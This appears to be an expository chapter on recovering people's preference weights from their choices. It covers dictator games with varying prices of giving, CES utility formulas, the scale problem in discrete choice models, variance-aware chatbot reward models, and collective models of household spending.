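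Monat thinks one can still get a rate out of the attitude. If people judge importance against a range they have in mind, the analyst should use that range for the scores as well. Buyers would set 0 and 10 at the worst and best prices they can imagine for a television, perhaps $6,000 and $4,000, even if the sets in the shop all cost between $5,050 and $5,200. A $150 difference then adds less than one point out of ten, and the analyst doesn't need to adjust the weight. Monat reports experiments that support this approach. It would work if people had such ranges in mind and could report them, but von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights obtained over other ranges.

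Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt also mention the possibility of treating importance judgments as a separate kind of evidence. They compare this to probability, which some theorists infer from the bets people accept and others measure by asking people directly. Importance judgments could likewise add information that choices do not contain. However, the analyst would still have to decide which scale of scores the judgments belong to, a question Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt left to future experiments. Until it is settled, a tenant cannot work out from "twice as important" how many euros to pay for a minute.

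## Sharing money at different prices

Experimental economists can study trade-offs without asking people what is important to them. They give people real money, let them share it with a stranger, and vary how much the stranger gets for each dollar a person gives up. The two values are money for oneself and money for the stranger, both measured in dollars.

In the standard dictator game, a subject receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, added prices. In one task, subjects divided 60 tokens, each worth 1 point to them if kept and 2 points to the stranger if passed on. Another task reversed these values. The *price of giving*, p, is what the subject loses for each point the stranger gains, so it is 0.5 in the first task and 2 in the second.

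### What a choice from a budget reveals

A subject who divides 60 tokens turns down the 60 other ways of dividing them, so one decision gives as much information as 60 pairwise choices. Decisions at different prices can also contradict each other. Suppose a subject keeps 55 tokens and passes 5 when giving is cheap, so that the subject gets 55 points and the stranger gets 10. When giving is expensive, the same subject keeps 5 tokens and passes 55, so the subject gets 10 points and the stranger gets 55. In each case, the other outcome would have cost only 37.5 of the 60 tokens. Nobody who has a stable ranking of the outcomes and prefers more money to less would make both choices.

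Economists rule out such contradictions with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. A choice reveals a preference for the chosen outcome over everything else in the budget, and these preferences form chains, such as A over B and B over C. Under GARP, if a chain leads from A to B, the person never chooses B when they could afford A with money to spare.

In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices at known prices is consistent with maximising a utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP (as stated in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003). If any such function fits, other than a trivial one that makes the person indifferent to everything, then a continuous, increasing and concave one fits too. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2012) point out that choices from straight-line budgets can therefore never show that a person prefers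 extremes to mixtures. If an indifference curve has a dent in it, the person never chooses a point in the dent, so an observer can draw the curve without the dent and still fit every choice.

Afriat's theorem establishes that a utility function exists, but not that it is unique. To narrow down the possibilities, the experimenter needs budget lines that cross. The ordinary dictator game changes only the amount of money to be shared, so its budget lines are parallel and each budget contains all the smaller ones. Choices along such lines can never contradict each other, and they don't show how a person would respond to a different price.

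### Eight budgets on paper and fifty on a screen

Andreoni and Miller's subjects were 176 economics students. Most made eight decisions on paper, and one group made eleven. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid out one decision picked at random. At a price of 1, students gave away 23% of the money on average, about as much as in earlier dictator games. The group with eleven decisions also saw more extreme prices. These students gave away an average of 14.8 out of 40 tokens at a price of 1/4, and 3.4 at a price of 4.

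Only 18 students broke any of the revealed preference axioms, and most of the violations were trivial. On Afriat's index of severity, a score of 0.9 means that the contradictions disappear if we assume that students preferred each choice only to what 90% of the budget could have bought. Only three students scored below 0.95. Passing the test is some evidence of consistency, because 78% of simulated subjects who chose at random over eight budgets contradicted themselves, but about one in five of these simulated subjects passed by luck.

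Many students followed one of three simple rules. Forty kept everything, 25 always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more for it. Economists often call people who equalise payoffs Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, because they maximise the smaller payoff. They use "utilitarian" for people who maximise the total.

Eight or eleven decisions were too few to fit a reliable curve to each student, so Andreoni and Miller pooled the remaining students into groups. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, solved this problem by collecting 50 decisions from each of 76 Berkeley students. For each decision, a randomly drawn budget line appeared on a screen and the student clicked on the point they wanted. The lines crossed so often that all 25,000 simulated random choosers contradicted themselves, and their consistency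 index averaged 0.60. Only eight students were perfectly consistent, and all eight kept everything every time. But 54 of the 76 scored above 0.9, a level that only 12 of the random choosers reached.

These data were enough to show the shape of some students' preferences without any formula. The economist Hal Varian had shown how to use GARP to find the tightest possible bounds on an indifference curve. For one student, the bounds enclosed an almost straight line with a slope of −1, so a dollar for the stranger was as good as a dollar for the student. For another, they enclosed a curve close to a right angle, so extra money for one person was worth almost nothing unless the other got more too.

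### Two numbers for each person

To summarise the shapes in between, both teams used a formula that is common in the study of consumer demand:

utility = [α·self^ρ + (1 − α)·other^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here self and other are the two payoffs, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on one's own payoff. ρ can take any value up to 1 and is usually taken to measure a person's willingness to give up equality for a larger total. At ρ = 1, the person cares only about the weighted total, while as ρ falls towards minus infinity, they care only about the smaller payoff. As ρ approaches 0, they spend fixed shares of the budget on themselves and the stranger, whatever the price.

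We can work out what such a person will choose in three steps. At any point, their trade-off rate, the amount of the stranger's money that makes up for one dollar of their own, is

[α/(1 − α)] × (other/self)^(1 − ρ).

The budget lets them turn one dollar of their own into 1/p dollars for the stranger. At the best affordable point these two rates are equal, which means that (self/other)^(1 − ρ) = p × α/(1 − α). Taking logarithms gives

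log(self/other) = [log(α/(1 − α)) + log p] / (1 − ρ).

At a price of 1, log p is zero and we have one equation with two unknowns. Someone who keeps $6 of $10 has a ratio of 1.5. David may do so because his α is 0.6 and his ρ is close to 0. But the ratio is also 1.5 for Carla, with an α of about 0.55 and a ρ of 0.5, and for Ewa, with an α of about 0.69 and a ρ of −1. No number of ordinary dictator games would distinguish them. Other prices do so immediately:

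| | α | ρ | Keeps / gives at p = 1 | At p = 2 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.55 | 0.5 | $6.00 / $4.00 | $7.50 / $1.25 | $4.29 / $11.43 |
| David | 0.60 | 0 | $6.00 / $4.00 | $6.00 / $2.00 | $6.00 / $8.00 |
| Ewa | 0.69 | −1 | $6.00 / $4.00 | $5.15 / $2.43 | $6.80 / $6.41 |

At p = 2, the ratio is 6 for Carla and 3 for David. Doubling the price multiplied Carla's ratio by four, which is 2 squared, so 1/(1 − ρ) = 2 and ρ = 0.5. The ratio at p = 1 then gives α. If people made no errors, two prices would be enough to find both ρ and α.

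This works if the price changes what people can afford but not how much they care about themselves or about equality. This assumption, called an exclusion restriction, is reasonable in an anonymous experiment with 50 similar screens. It would fail if, for example, people took a low price as a hint that the experimenter expected them to give.

Ewa has the highest weight on herself but gives the most when giving is expensive. Andreoni and Miller's estimates show a similar pattern. The students who came close to equal payoffs had an α of 0.65 and a ρ of −0.35, and those who came close to maximising the total had an α of 0.58 and a ρ of 0.67. At a price of 1, these figures imply that the equalisers keep 1.6 times as much as they give and the maximisers 2.5 times as much, even though the maximisers have the lower α. Reading α as a measure of selfishness without looking at ρ is therefore risky.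 Under the formula, among people who keep the same majority share at a price of 1, those with a higher ρ always have a lower α, so we would expect the two to be negatively correlated. Fisman and colleagues found this correlation among the students for whom they estimated both numbers.

They could do this for only 45 of the 76, because the others were too inconsistent or too selfish. For somebody who always keeps everything, α is 1 and the second term vanishes, so any ρ fits equally well. Somebody with an α of 0.9 who cares only about the weighted total would start giving once it cost them less than 11 cents to give the other person a dollar. At higher prices, this person's choices look the same as those of someone who would never give.

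*The Distributional Preferences of Americans* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2014) used the same design with a much broader sample, 1,002 adults in an American internet panel. It could not reject equal weights on self and other for a third of them, or complete selfishness for 15%. Similar shares leaned clearly towards equality (24%) and towards the total (28%). People with a higher ρ were less likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012, after allowing for demographic differences and state of residence. So ρ is related to behaviour outside the experiment, though this doesn't establish what ρ is.

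### A different formula gives a different weight

The value of α also depends on a decision that the analyst makes before seeing any data. One variant of the formula raises α and 1 − α to the power of 1 − ρ. It can describe exactly the same people, but the equation becomes

log(self/other) = log(α/(1 − α)) + log p / (1 − ρ).

In this version, α is the share that a person keeps at a price of 1. Carla, David and Ewa all have an α of 0.6, though their choices are the same as before. Switching between the formulas only changes the normalisation, so it doesn't affect predictions, but it does affect any statement about who puts more weight on themselves.

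Inukai, Shimodaira and Shiozawa (2022), in *Revisiting CES Utility Functions for Distributional Preferences*, show that α barely affects the split under the standard formula when ρ is very low. At ρ = −10 and a price of 1, raising α from 0.25 to 0.75 increases the share a person keeps only from about 47.5% to 52.5%. For someone who keeps two thirds, α has to be 0.9995, which looks like almost total selfishness. Inukai and colleagues therefore use the standard formula when ρ is positive and the variant when it is negative. When they refitted the choices of the 76 Berkeley students, two students whose choices were visibly different had α values of 0.99 and practically 1 under the standard formula, compared with 0.80 and 0.92 under the combined formula.

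They also object to reading ρ as a choice between equality and efficiency, meaning a larger total. Someone who always keeps four times as much as the stranger gets has a very low ρ, because the ratio doesn't change with the price. On the usual reading, this person favours equality, even though the payoffs are never close to equal. Strictly speaking, ρ measures how far people shift money towards whoever can get it more cheaply. The two readings are nearly equivalent for people who split the money roughly evenly at a price of 1.

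### Two places for the same curve

Even when the formula is settled, choices don't show whether its curve describes what a person values or how they trade values off. Carla, with a ρ of 0.5, ranks divisions by (0.55 × √self + 0.45 × √other)². At a price of 2, she prefers her own division ($7.50 for herself and $1.25 for the other person) to David's ($6 and $2). Her preference can be explained in two ways.

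The curve may be part of either the value content or the aggregation. If it is part of the value content, money has diminishing returns, so $4 does a person only twice as much good as $1, and Carla adds up the two people's benefits with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Her division then scores 2.01 and David's 1.98. If it is part of the aggregation, each dollar does as much good as the last, but Carla combines the payoffs by a rule that favours whoever has less. The rule averages the square roots of the payoffs, using the same weights, and squares the result, which gives 4.04 for her division and 3.93 for David's. Squaring positive numbers never changes which is larger, so both explanations give the same ranking of divisions at every price.

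There are also many explanations in between. If the good that money does is money^k, and the combining rule uses an exponent r in place of ρ, then the choices depend only on the product k × r. For Carla the product is 0.5, which could be 0.5 × 1, 1 × 0.5 or 0.75 × 2/3. Varying the price lets us estimate the product very well, but not k and r separately.

The label "utilitarian" is therefore misleading. In philosophy, a utilitarian adds up well-being, not dollars. A utilitarian who believes that money has diminishing returns will often accept less total money to make the payoffs more equal, as would someone who values equality in itself. Fisman and colleagues describe the curvature of the utility function as a measure of aversion to inequality, which is correct only if the content is linear in money.

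The small stakes give some reason to think that the value of money to each student was nearly proportional to the amount. A hundred tokens were worth about $33 to the Berkeley students, and the thirtieth dollar buys a student roughly as much as the first. Diminishing returns therefore can't easily explain strongly negative values of ρ, and a rule about fair shares seems more likely. But this argument relies on what we know about students and money, not on their choices. It also assumes that the students thought of the payment as a small addition to what they already had. A student who treated the tokens as all anybody owned might have seen steep diminishing returns.

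The other ambiguities haven't gone away either. An α of 0.5 looks like perfect impartiality, but it could belong to someone who cares twice as much about themselves and thinks that the stranger needs the money twice as badly. And when ρ is 1, a weight of 0.6 on oneself and 0.4 on the stranger gives the same ranking as a weight of 0.5 on the total plus 0.1 on being ahead, because

0.6·self + 0.4·other = 0.5·(self + other) + 0.1·(self − other).

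Some people seem to care about being ahead or behind. Andreoni and Miller let 34 students reduce the value of everyone's tokens, which cost the students money. Eight did, mostly when the stranger was about to receive more than they were. In the standard formula, more money for either person never makes an outcome worse, so no values of α and ρ can describe these eight.

### What scarcity did

If α and ρ measure how people trade values off, do hard times change them? The Berkeley experiment of 2004 took place during a boom. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2013), in *How Did the Great Recession Impact Social Preferences?*, repeated it at the same laboratory in 2011, while the American economy was still struggling. In 2010 and 2011 they also ran a version with losses, in which both people started with 100 tokens and every division left at least one of them with less.

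| | Boom (2004) | Recession (2011) | Recession with losses (2010–2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 76 | 72 | 141 |
| Average share of tokens kept | 79% | 87% | 91% |
| Median α | 0.778 | 0.952 | 0.995 |
| Subjects with a usable ρ | 61 | 44 | 71 |
| Median ρ | 0.089 | 0.377 | 0.535 |
| Subjects with ρ above 0.95 | 1 | 7 | 13 |

People in the recession samples kept more for themselves, and those who shared gave more weight to the total amount. The rise in ρ doesn't explain the rise in α, because if behaviour at a price of 1 had stayed the same, a higher ρ would have meant a lower α. The share of tokens kept also rose, so the finding that people kept more doesn't depend on the formula.

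The evidence on ρ is weaker. When Fisman and colleagues separated the effect of the recession from that of losses in the laboratory, the recession raised the median ρ by 0.22 and the losses raised it by 0.23. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, although the two together clearly were. The recession had a large effect at the upper quartile (0.47) but none at the lower quartile. For α, the recession added 0.08 and the losses added another 0.04, though the 0.04 could be due to chance. The 2013 draft calls the effect of losses modest, but the later version, *How Did Distributional Preferences Change During the Great Recession?* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2015), describes laboratory losses as having "the same impact" as the recession.

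Selfish subjects complicate the comparison further. Nobody can estimate ρ for people who keep practically everything, and they made up 20% of the sample in 2004, 39% in 2011 and 50% with losses. If equality-minded people were the most likely to turn selfish in the recession, the median ρ of everyone else would rise even if no individual's ρ had changed. In the worst case, all of the extra selfish subjects in 2011 would otherwise have had the lowest values of ρ. Removing the same proportion from the bottom of the 2004 sample would raise its median to roughly 0.2, still well below 0.377, so selection could explain nearly half of the increase at most. The researchers also note that subjects with a ρ above 0.95 grew as a share of everyone tested, including the selfish. But many people in the recession samples were nearly selfish, and their ρ is estimated from the few occasions when they gave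 anything.

In 2007, John List gave pairs of people $5 each and gave one member of each pair another $5 to share. In some versions, this person could also take money from the other. Fisman and colleagues report that the option to take made more people give nothing, so changing the options changed self-interest without a recession. But each dollar given or taken in List's experiment changed the other person's payoff by exactly one dollar. Because the price was always 1, his results can't show whether ρ changed as well.

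The recession's effect is harder to isolate, because seven years separate the samples and no student took part in both. Fisman and colleagues checked that the university's intake had hardly changed. The share of students from families earning less than $80,000, for instance, went from 52.3% to 53.0%. Among the participants, the share studying economics or business fell from 26% to 11%, which should have made the recession samples more generous, since earlier studies had linked economics with selfishness. But the researchers had only averages for each session, not each subject's background, and they accept that they can't fully exclude other causes. The version with losses was meant to help isolate the recession's effect, but most of its subjects took part a year before those in the version without losses. On the one day when both versions ran, people kept slightly more with losses (90%) than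 without (87%).

Even if the recession did cause the change, a higher α doesn't show that students came to care less about other people. A dollar may have come to matter more to them because their rent was harder to pay, which would be a change in value content. If the students had fully taken into account that the stranger was in the same recession, the stranger's greater need would have cancelled out their own. But they may not have, because they could only guess at a stranger's bills. To tell a change in weight from a change in content, the experimenters needed to know how much good the students thought a dollar would do for themselves and for the stranger.

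## Strong preferences or consistent choices: the scale problem in choice surveys

The researchers who varied the price of giving couldn't estimate both numbers for some students, partly because these students chose too inconsistently. Transport and environmental economists ask hundreds or thousands of people to choose between, say, two train journeys or two plans for a wetland. Nearly everyone gives a few answers that don't fit with the rest, so these economists can't set inconsistent people aside as easily. Their models treat the inconsistency as random error, but the size of that error is also unknown, and choices alone can't separate it from the weights.

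### Only the product matters

In a *discrete choice model*, the utility of an option is a weighted sum of its attributes plus an error:

U = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε.

The x's are measured attributes, such as minutes and euros, and the β's are a person's weights on them. The error ε covers everything else that affects the choice, such as a misread question or a dislike of a particular station. As in the additive model, each β already combines content and weight.

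The *scale parameter*, α, measures how small the error is. If the standard deviation of the error halves, α doubles. Write V for the weighted sum without the error. With the error distribution that these models usually assume, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, except that α now multiplies the gap in utility:

α(V(A) − V(B)) = αβ₁ × (difference in x₁) + αβ₂ × (difference in x₂) + …

α and the β's never appear except as these products, so if we double every β and halve α, every probability stays the same. Analysts often say that they set α to 1. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, point out that this is only another way of saying that they estimate the product.

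Suppose a fast train saves 20 minutes and costs €2 more than a slow one. Finn takes it 60% of the time and Greta 69% of the time. If the fare difference rises to €4, Finn takes it 45% of the time and Greta 40%. Two descriptions of Greta fit equally well:

| | Weight on a minute | Weight on a euro | α | Fast train at +€2 | Fast train at +€4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | −0.05 | −0.30 | 1 | 60% | 45% |
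| Greta, if she cares twice as much | −0.10 | −0.60 | 1 | 69% | 40% |
| Greta, if her errors are half as large | −0.05 | −0.30 | 2 | 69% | 40% |

The ratio of the weights is the same in every row because α multiplies both weights and cancels. A minute is worth 0.05/0.30 of a euro, or about 17 cents, so both travellers would pay €10 to save an hour. Economists call this trade-off rate *willingness to pay* when one of the goods is money. We can also read it from the choices. Twenty minutes are worth €3.33 to both people, so at that fare difference both would take the fast train half the time. Greta's choices change faster on either side of that price.

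Planners who only want the value of travel time can therefore often ignore the scale parameter. But Carson (2019) shows that the ratio's standard error is undefined, because the estimated cost weight never rules out a true weight arbitrarily close to zero, and dividing by such a weight gives an enormous number.

We can't tell from the ratio whether Greta would gain more from a faster line than Finn, or whether she just read the questions more carefully. This also matters for forecasts. If a tiring questionnaire caused Finn's errors, they may be half as large at the station, and he would then take the fast train 69% of the time instead of the 60% we would predict from the survey.

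### Different tastes or different errors?

Each respondent usually answers too few questions for researchers to estimate that person's weights well, so researchers estimate how the weights vary across the population. In a *mixed logit* model, each person's weights are drawn from a distribution, and the researcher estimates its averages, spreads and correlations. Most applications assume a normal distribution.

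From 1999 onwards, the choice modeller Jordan Louviere and various co-authors argued that much of what these models report as differences in taste is really differences in scale. On this view, many people want roughly the same things but some of them choose more erratically. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a paper that Louviere co-wrote, built a model to separate the two. In the simplest version of this model, known as G-MNL, person n's weight on attribute k is

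βₙₖ = σₙ × (bₖ + dₙₖ).

Here bₖ is the average weight, dₙₖ is the person's deviation from it, and σₙ is the person's scale, which multiplies all of their weights. A still simpler model, S-MNL, sets every deviation to zero, so people differ only in scale.

Fiebig and colleagues acknowledged that Greta's two descriptions are hard to tell apart, because a difference in scale is observationally equivalent to making all the weights proportionally larger or smaller. But it seemed possible to separate the two across a whole population, because scale changes all of a person's weights together, while one might expect tastes to vary from attribute to attribute.

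Fiebig and colleagues tried the models on ten surveys covering medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. On two standard measures of fit that penalise extra parameters, G-MNL did best in seven surveys, S-MNL in three and the usual mixed logit in none. G-MNL was also better at describing two kinds of unusual respondent: those who decide almost entirely by one attribute and those whose answers look nearly random. Scale alone produced a larger share of the improvement in fit for medical choices and mobile phones than for pizza, holidays and charge cards. The researchers tentatively suggested that scale varies more when the options are complex.

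### The same survey with and without a scale parameter

Hess and Rose accept that people differ in scale, but deny that these models can measure it. They argue that each person's choices depend only on the products αβ, so any survey can show at most how these products are distributed across a population. Differences in scale make the products for time, cost and everything else rise and fall together, but a mixed logit that allows correlated weights can reproduce this pattern without a separate scale parameter.

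If models with and without a separate scale parameter allow the same distributions of the products of scale and weights, they are the same model in two notations and must fit equally well. If the model with the scale parameter allows different distributions and fits better, its distributions may simply have a more suitable shape. Neither result is evidence about scale. Fiebig and colleagues compared normally distributed weights with normally distributed weights multiplied by a lognormal scale, which is always positive and has a long upper tail. The multiplication produces a distribution with much longer tails, which could by itself explain the better fit.

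Hess and Rose illustrate this with a 2004 Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in time and cost. The table gives each model's log-likelihood, where values closer to zero indicate a better fit. An extra parameter normally has to raise the log-likelihood by about 2 to be a significant improvement.

| Weights on time and cost | Without separate scale | With separate scale | Gain |
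|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | −11,378.7 | −10,257.3 | 1,121.4 |
| Normal, uncorrelated | −9,663.6 | −9,367.5 | 296.1 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 | 306.7 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 | 136.4 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 | 2.8 |

The gain in the first row is very large, but scale is the only thing in that model that can differ between people, so it picks up differences of every kind. The estimated value of travel time also falls from about 38 to 9 Danish kroner an hour. Changing one person's scale doesn't change their willingness to pay, but a poor model of how people differ can still badly distort the estimate.

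With normally distributed weights, adding scale improves the fit by about 300, which earlier researchers would have taken as proof that scale varies. But the normal distribution was a bad assumption, because in the correlated version without scale, the estimates imply that about 37% of travellers would prefer a slower trip.

The lognormal distribution avoids this and also makes the comparison fair, because the product of two lognormals is another lognormal. If the weights are uncorrelated, adding scale still improves the fit by 136, but only because it makes them correlated. Allowing correlation directly gives practically the same fit, and adding scale to that model improves it by only 2.8. Hess and Rose attribute the 2.8 to error in the simulations used to estimate the models, since the two models with correlation are mathematically equivalent. Three numbers can describe how two weights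 vary and covary, but the model with both correlation and scale has four, so many combinations of the four give the same predictions.

The argument doesn't depend on this one survey with two attributes, and more surveys wouldn't change it. Fiebig and colleagues' results do show that normally distributed weights often fit badly, which is useful to forecasters. But their hypothesis about complex options loses most of its support, because differences in taste could have produced the improvement they credited to scale.

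### What each model can represent

Weights might be correlated for many reasons besides scale. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, mention anglers who care more than average about both the fish stock and the beauty of a site, and Alpine hikers who like both mountain huts and easy trails. In another of their examples, a researcher finds a correlation of 0.3 between the weights that buyers of efficient appliances put on rebates and on cheap loans. Some buyers may respond to any financial offer, which raises the correlation. Others may hate borrowing and so prefer rebates, which lowers it. Differences in scale also raise it. The researcher sees only the combined result, and no analysis of the same choices can show how much each of the three causes contributed.

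Hess and Train go through the common models on this basis:

| Model | How people can differ | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| S-MNL | One factor multiplies all of a person's weights | Everyone has the same trade-off rates |
| Mixed logit, uncorrelated | Each weight varies separately | No differences in scale |
| G-MNL, usual version | Each weight varies, and one factor multiplies them all | One parameter has to account for every correlation |
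| Mixed logit, fully correlated | Weights vary in any pattern of correlation | Can't separate scale from other causes |
| Latent class | There are several types of people, each with its own weights | Can't separate scale from other causes |

Despite its name, G-MNL is a restricted kind of mixed logit. With ten attributes, a fully correlated mixed logit has 45 correlations, while the usual G-MNL has a single scale parameter in their place. That parameter will be significant whenever the weights are correlated in a way that one common factor can partly reproduce. If researchers add the missing correlations, they can separate scale from taste only through the distributions they assume for each. With lognormal scale and normal tastes, for example, the "scale" estimate captures whatever variation is closer to lognormal than normal.

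The usual G-MNL also leaves the population's average willingness to pay undefined. Its cost weights include values near zero, and people with such weights would pay almost any price. Some researchers instead write the model directly in terms of each person's willingness to pay and a price weight that multiplies everything. Hess and Train recommend this form as convenient, but they point out that it doesn't remove scale, as some had believed, because the price weight still contains it.

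They don't insist on the most general model. Keane and Wasi tested models on ten datasets and found that a full set of correlations was often unnecessary, but that different restrictions suited different datasets. Researchers can test whether the correlations have the pattern that scale alone would produce, but passing this test would not establish that scale produced the pattern.

### Measuring the causes of error

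To learn about scale, researchers need evidence about the errors. One option is to use a measured variable that affects how erratically people choose, such as the number of options in each question. Researchers then let α depend on that variable and keep the weights the same. They are assuming that harder questions make people less consistent without changing what they want, which is an exclusion restriction. They can check whether all the weights estimated from the harder questions are smaller by the same factor, as they should be if the assumption holds.

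The check is stronger if the harder questions are assigned at random, since the two groups should then have similar tastes. It is weaker for comparing, say, young and old respondents. If old people's weights are all twice as large, they may be choosing more carefully, or they may care twice as much about everything in the survey. Hess and Rose recommend using measured causes but warn that the estimates can still pick up differences in taste that the model leaves out.

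The check can also miss real differences in preferences. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated two groups of 5,000 people who chose between options with four attributes. The first group had weights of 0.5, −0.5, 2 and −2. The second ignored the first two attributes, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and −1, and made larger errors. A statistical test nevertheless found no significant difference between the groups' preferences after allowing for scale, which was estimated to be about a third as large in the second group (p = 0.9995). More choices would have revealed the difference, because the two groups' weights are not proportional.

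Davis and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a real survey of 318 people about compensating for damage to marine wildlife. They picked out 68 people who seemed to have answered at random. The test did not reject the hypothesis that these people had the same preferences as everyone else, with a scale about 0.00000002 times as large (p = 0.08). More data wouldn't have helped, because any weights fit when the scale is practically zero, just as any ρ fitted the students who kept all the money. They recommend reporting the weights separately for each group after adjusting for scale, so that readers can see when a group has no detectable preferences.

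Researchers can also record things other than choices, such as how long people take or whether they say they understood the survey. Treating these records as direct measures of scale is risky, because a quick respondent may be careless or may have strong preferences that make the questions easy. Hess and Stathopoulos (2013), in *Linking response quality to survey engagement*, therefore treat engagement as a hidden variable that affects both the choices and several imperfect indicators. One set of equations links engagement to the indicators, and another links it to α. The two parts were strongly connected in their data, and the model could attribute part of the variation between people to scale. This requires assuming that engagement affects consistency but not taste. Someone who never takes the train may be both bored by a survey about trains and indifferent to train times, and the model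 would count the indifference as error.

### Two anchor questions

Chatbot developers face a version of the same problem. They train a *reward model*, a program that predicts from people's comparisons how much they will like an answer. Some reward models predict two numbers for each answer, a mean r and a standard deviation s, to show how much opinions of it vary. If the variation is normal, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

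Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is one point above B's and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 76%. If the gap is two points and both standard deviations are 2, it is also 76%. Comparisons alone can't fix this common factor, but *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that two additional yes-or-no questions about each answer can.

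The questions ask whether the answer reaches a lower threshold, say "acceptable", and a higher one, say "good". Put the thresholds at 0 and 1. If 84% of ratings call an answer acceptable, the normal distribution implies that its mean is one standard deviation above 0. If 50% call it good, its mean is exactly 1. So r = 1 and s = 1. For another answer with 69% and 50%, the mean is again 1 but lies only half a standard deviation above 0, so s = 2. The two answers are equally good on average, and opinions differ more about the second. In general, if z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, then

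s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Besides normality, the proof assumes that the same underlying judgement drives the comparisons and the answers to both questions, and that the thresholds are fixed. The assumption about thresholds matters most, because the distance from "acceptable" to "good" becomes the unit of measurement, and everyone has to use the same unit. If Greta's two thresholds are twice as far apart as Finn's, whether she cares more than he does again becomes unclear, because the answer depends on what she means by "good".

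In simulations with known means and standard deviations, the model recovered both only with anchors. The tests on real comparisons are harder to interpret because no people answered the anchor questions. Instead, the researchers took the labels from an existing reward model or from a language model acting as a judge, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. With one of these sets of labels, accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model to 80.4%, but on a second benchmark it fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. Baselines for the label sources scored between 82 and 93% on the first benchmark, so much of the improvement may come from information about good answers already in those sources rather than from separating r from s.

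### Signals of preference strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals that may show how strong a preference is, such as response time. The method uses only the order of these signals, so it needs no formula for turning seconds into utility. If someone picks A over B in 1.2 seconds and C over D in 2.3 seconds, it infers only that the utility gap between A and B is larger. It ranks comparisons within groups, such as all those by the same person, and trains the reward model to put the utility gaps in the same order. If a group has only one comparison, there is nothing to rank it against, and the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

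Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that a ranking of utility gaps can, under suitable conditions, determine utilities except for their zero point and unit. The chain of equal trade-offs in the office example also compared one step in value with another, and it too left the unit arbitrary. Ranking each person's answers separately prevents a naturally slow reader from appearing to have weak preferences, but it discards any evidence that one person cares more than another.

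The method assumes that within each group, a stronger signal goes with a stronger preference. Whether this holds depends on the signal. Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals on a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four judgements of each pair. Response times worked badly, possibly because they included the time workers spent filling in ratings and reasons. Using workers' own statements that a preference was slight or clear improved accuracy on a benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Using agreement among the four judgements improved accuracy by 3 percentage points and matched the ordinary model's final result with about 30% fewer comparisons.

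Agreement can be a misleading measure of how strong preferences are, though. Four people who agree may each have only a slight preference, and four who split evenly may all have strong ones. Agreement measures strength only if the four share the same tastes and their choices differ only by random error, which is the assumption Louviere and his critics were arguing about.

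## Household spending: recovering each member's preferences and influence

Economists compared Berkeley students before and during the recession, but could not tell whether the students had come to care less about strangers or to need money more. An event that changed only how much weight each person's interests received would have helped them distinguish the two. Economists who study families believe they have found such events, such as changes to divorce law.

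A couple's spending combines two people's preferences, much as one person's choice combines several values. Economists usually know how much the household spent in total on food and heating, but not who ate the food or who got their way about the heating. Chiappori and Ekeland asked when these totals are enough to recover what each member wants and how much influence each has.

### Two people, one budget

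The traditional approach treats a household as one person with one utility function. The *collective model*, which Chiappori introduced in 1988, gives each member their own. It does not specify how the members make decisions and assumes only that the result is *efficient*, meaning that no other affordable purchases would make one member better off without making another worse off.

For a couple, Alma and Boris, this is equivalent to choosing the purchases that maximise

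μ × U(Alma) + (1 − μ) × U(Boris)

within the household's budget. The two U's are their utilities, and μ, a number between 0 and 1, is Alma's *Pareto weight*. To see where the weight comes from, imagine plotting every pair of utilities that the couple can afford. The efficient pairs form the outer edge of the plot. If both people have diminishing returns, this edge bulges outwards, so a straight line can touch it at any point without cutting through the plot. The slope of that line gives the ratio of the weights. If μ is 1, Alma decides everything.

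In this model, the utilities represent what each household member values, and the Pareto weights represent how the household trades those utilities off against each other. The weights may depend on prices, income or anything else that affects each member's influence, while the utilities stay the same.

*New Developments in Aggregation Economics* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2011) calls comparisons of weights between members meaningless because of the rescaling ambiguity. A μ of 0.6, for example, doesn't show that Alma has more power than Boris. But once we fix a scale for each utility, a rise in μ does show that Alma's position has improved.

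### What the total leaves open

Without further assumptions, the couple's spending reveals very little about its members. *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2009) concludes that the general version of the model is not identified. We can't tell from spending whether the members share the goods, as they share heating, or consume them separately, as they do food, because any spending pattern that fits the model under one assumption also fits it under the other. Even if we know which goods they share, a continuum of different utilities and weights produces the same spending at all prices.

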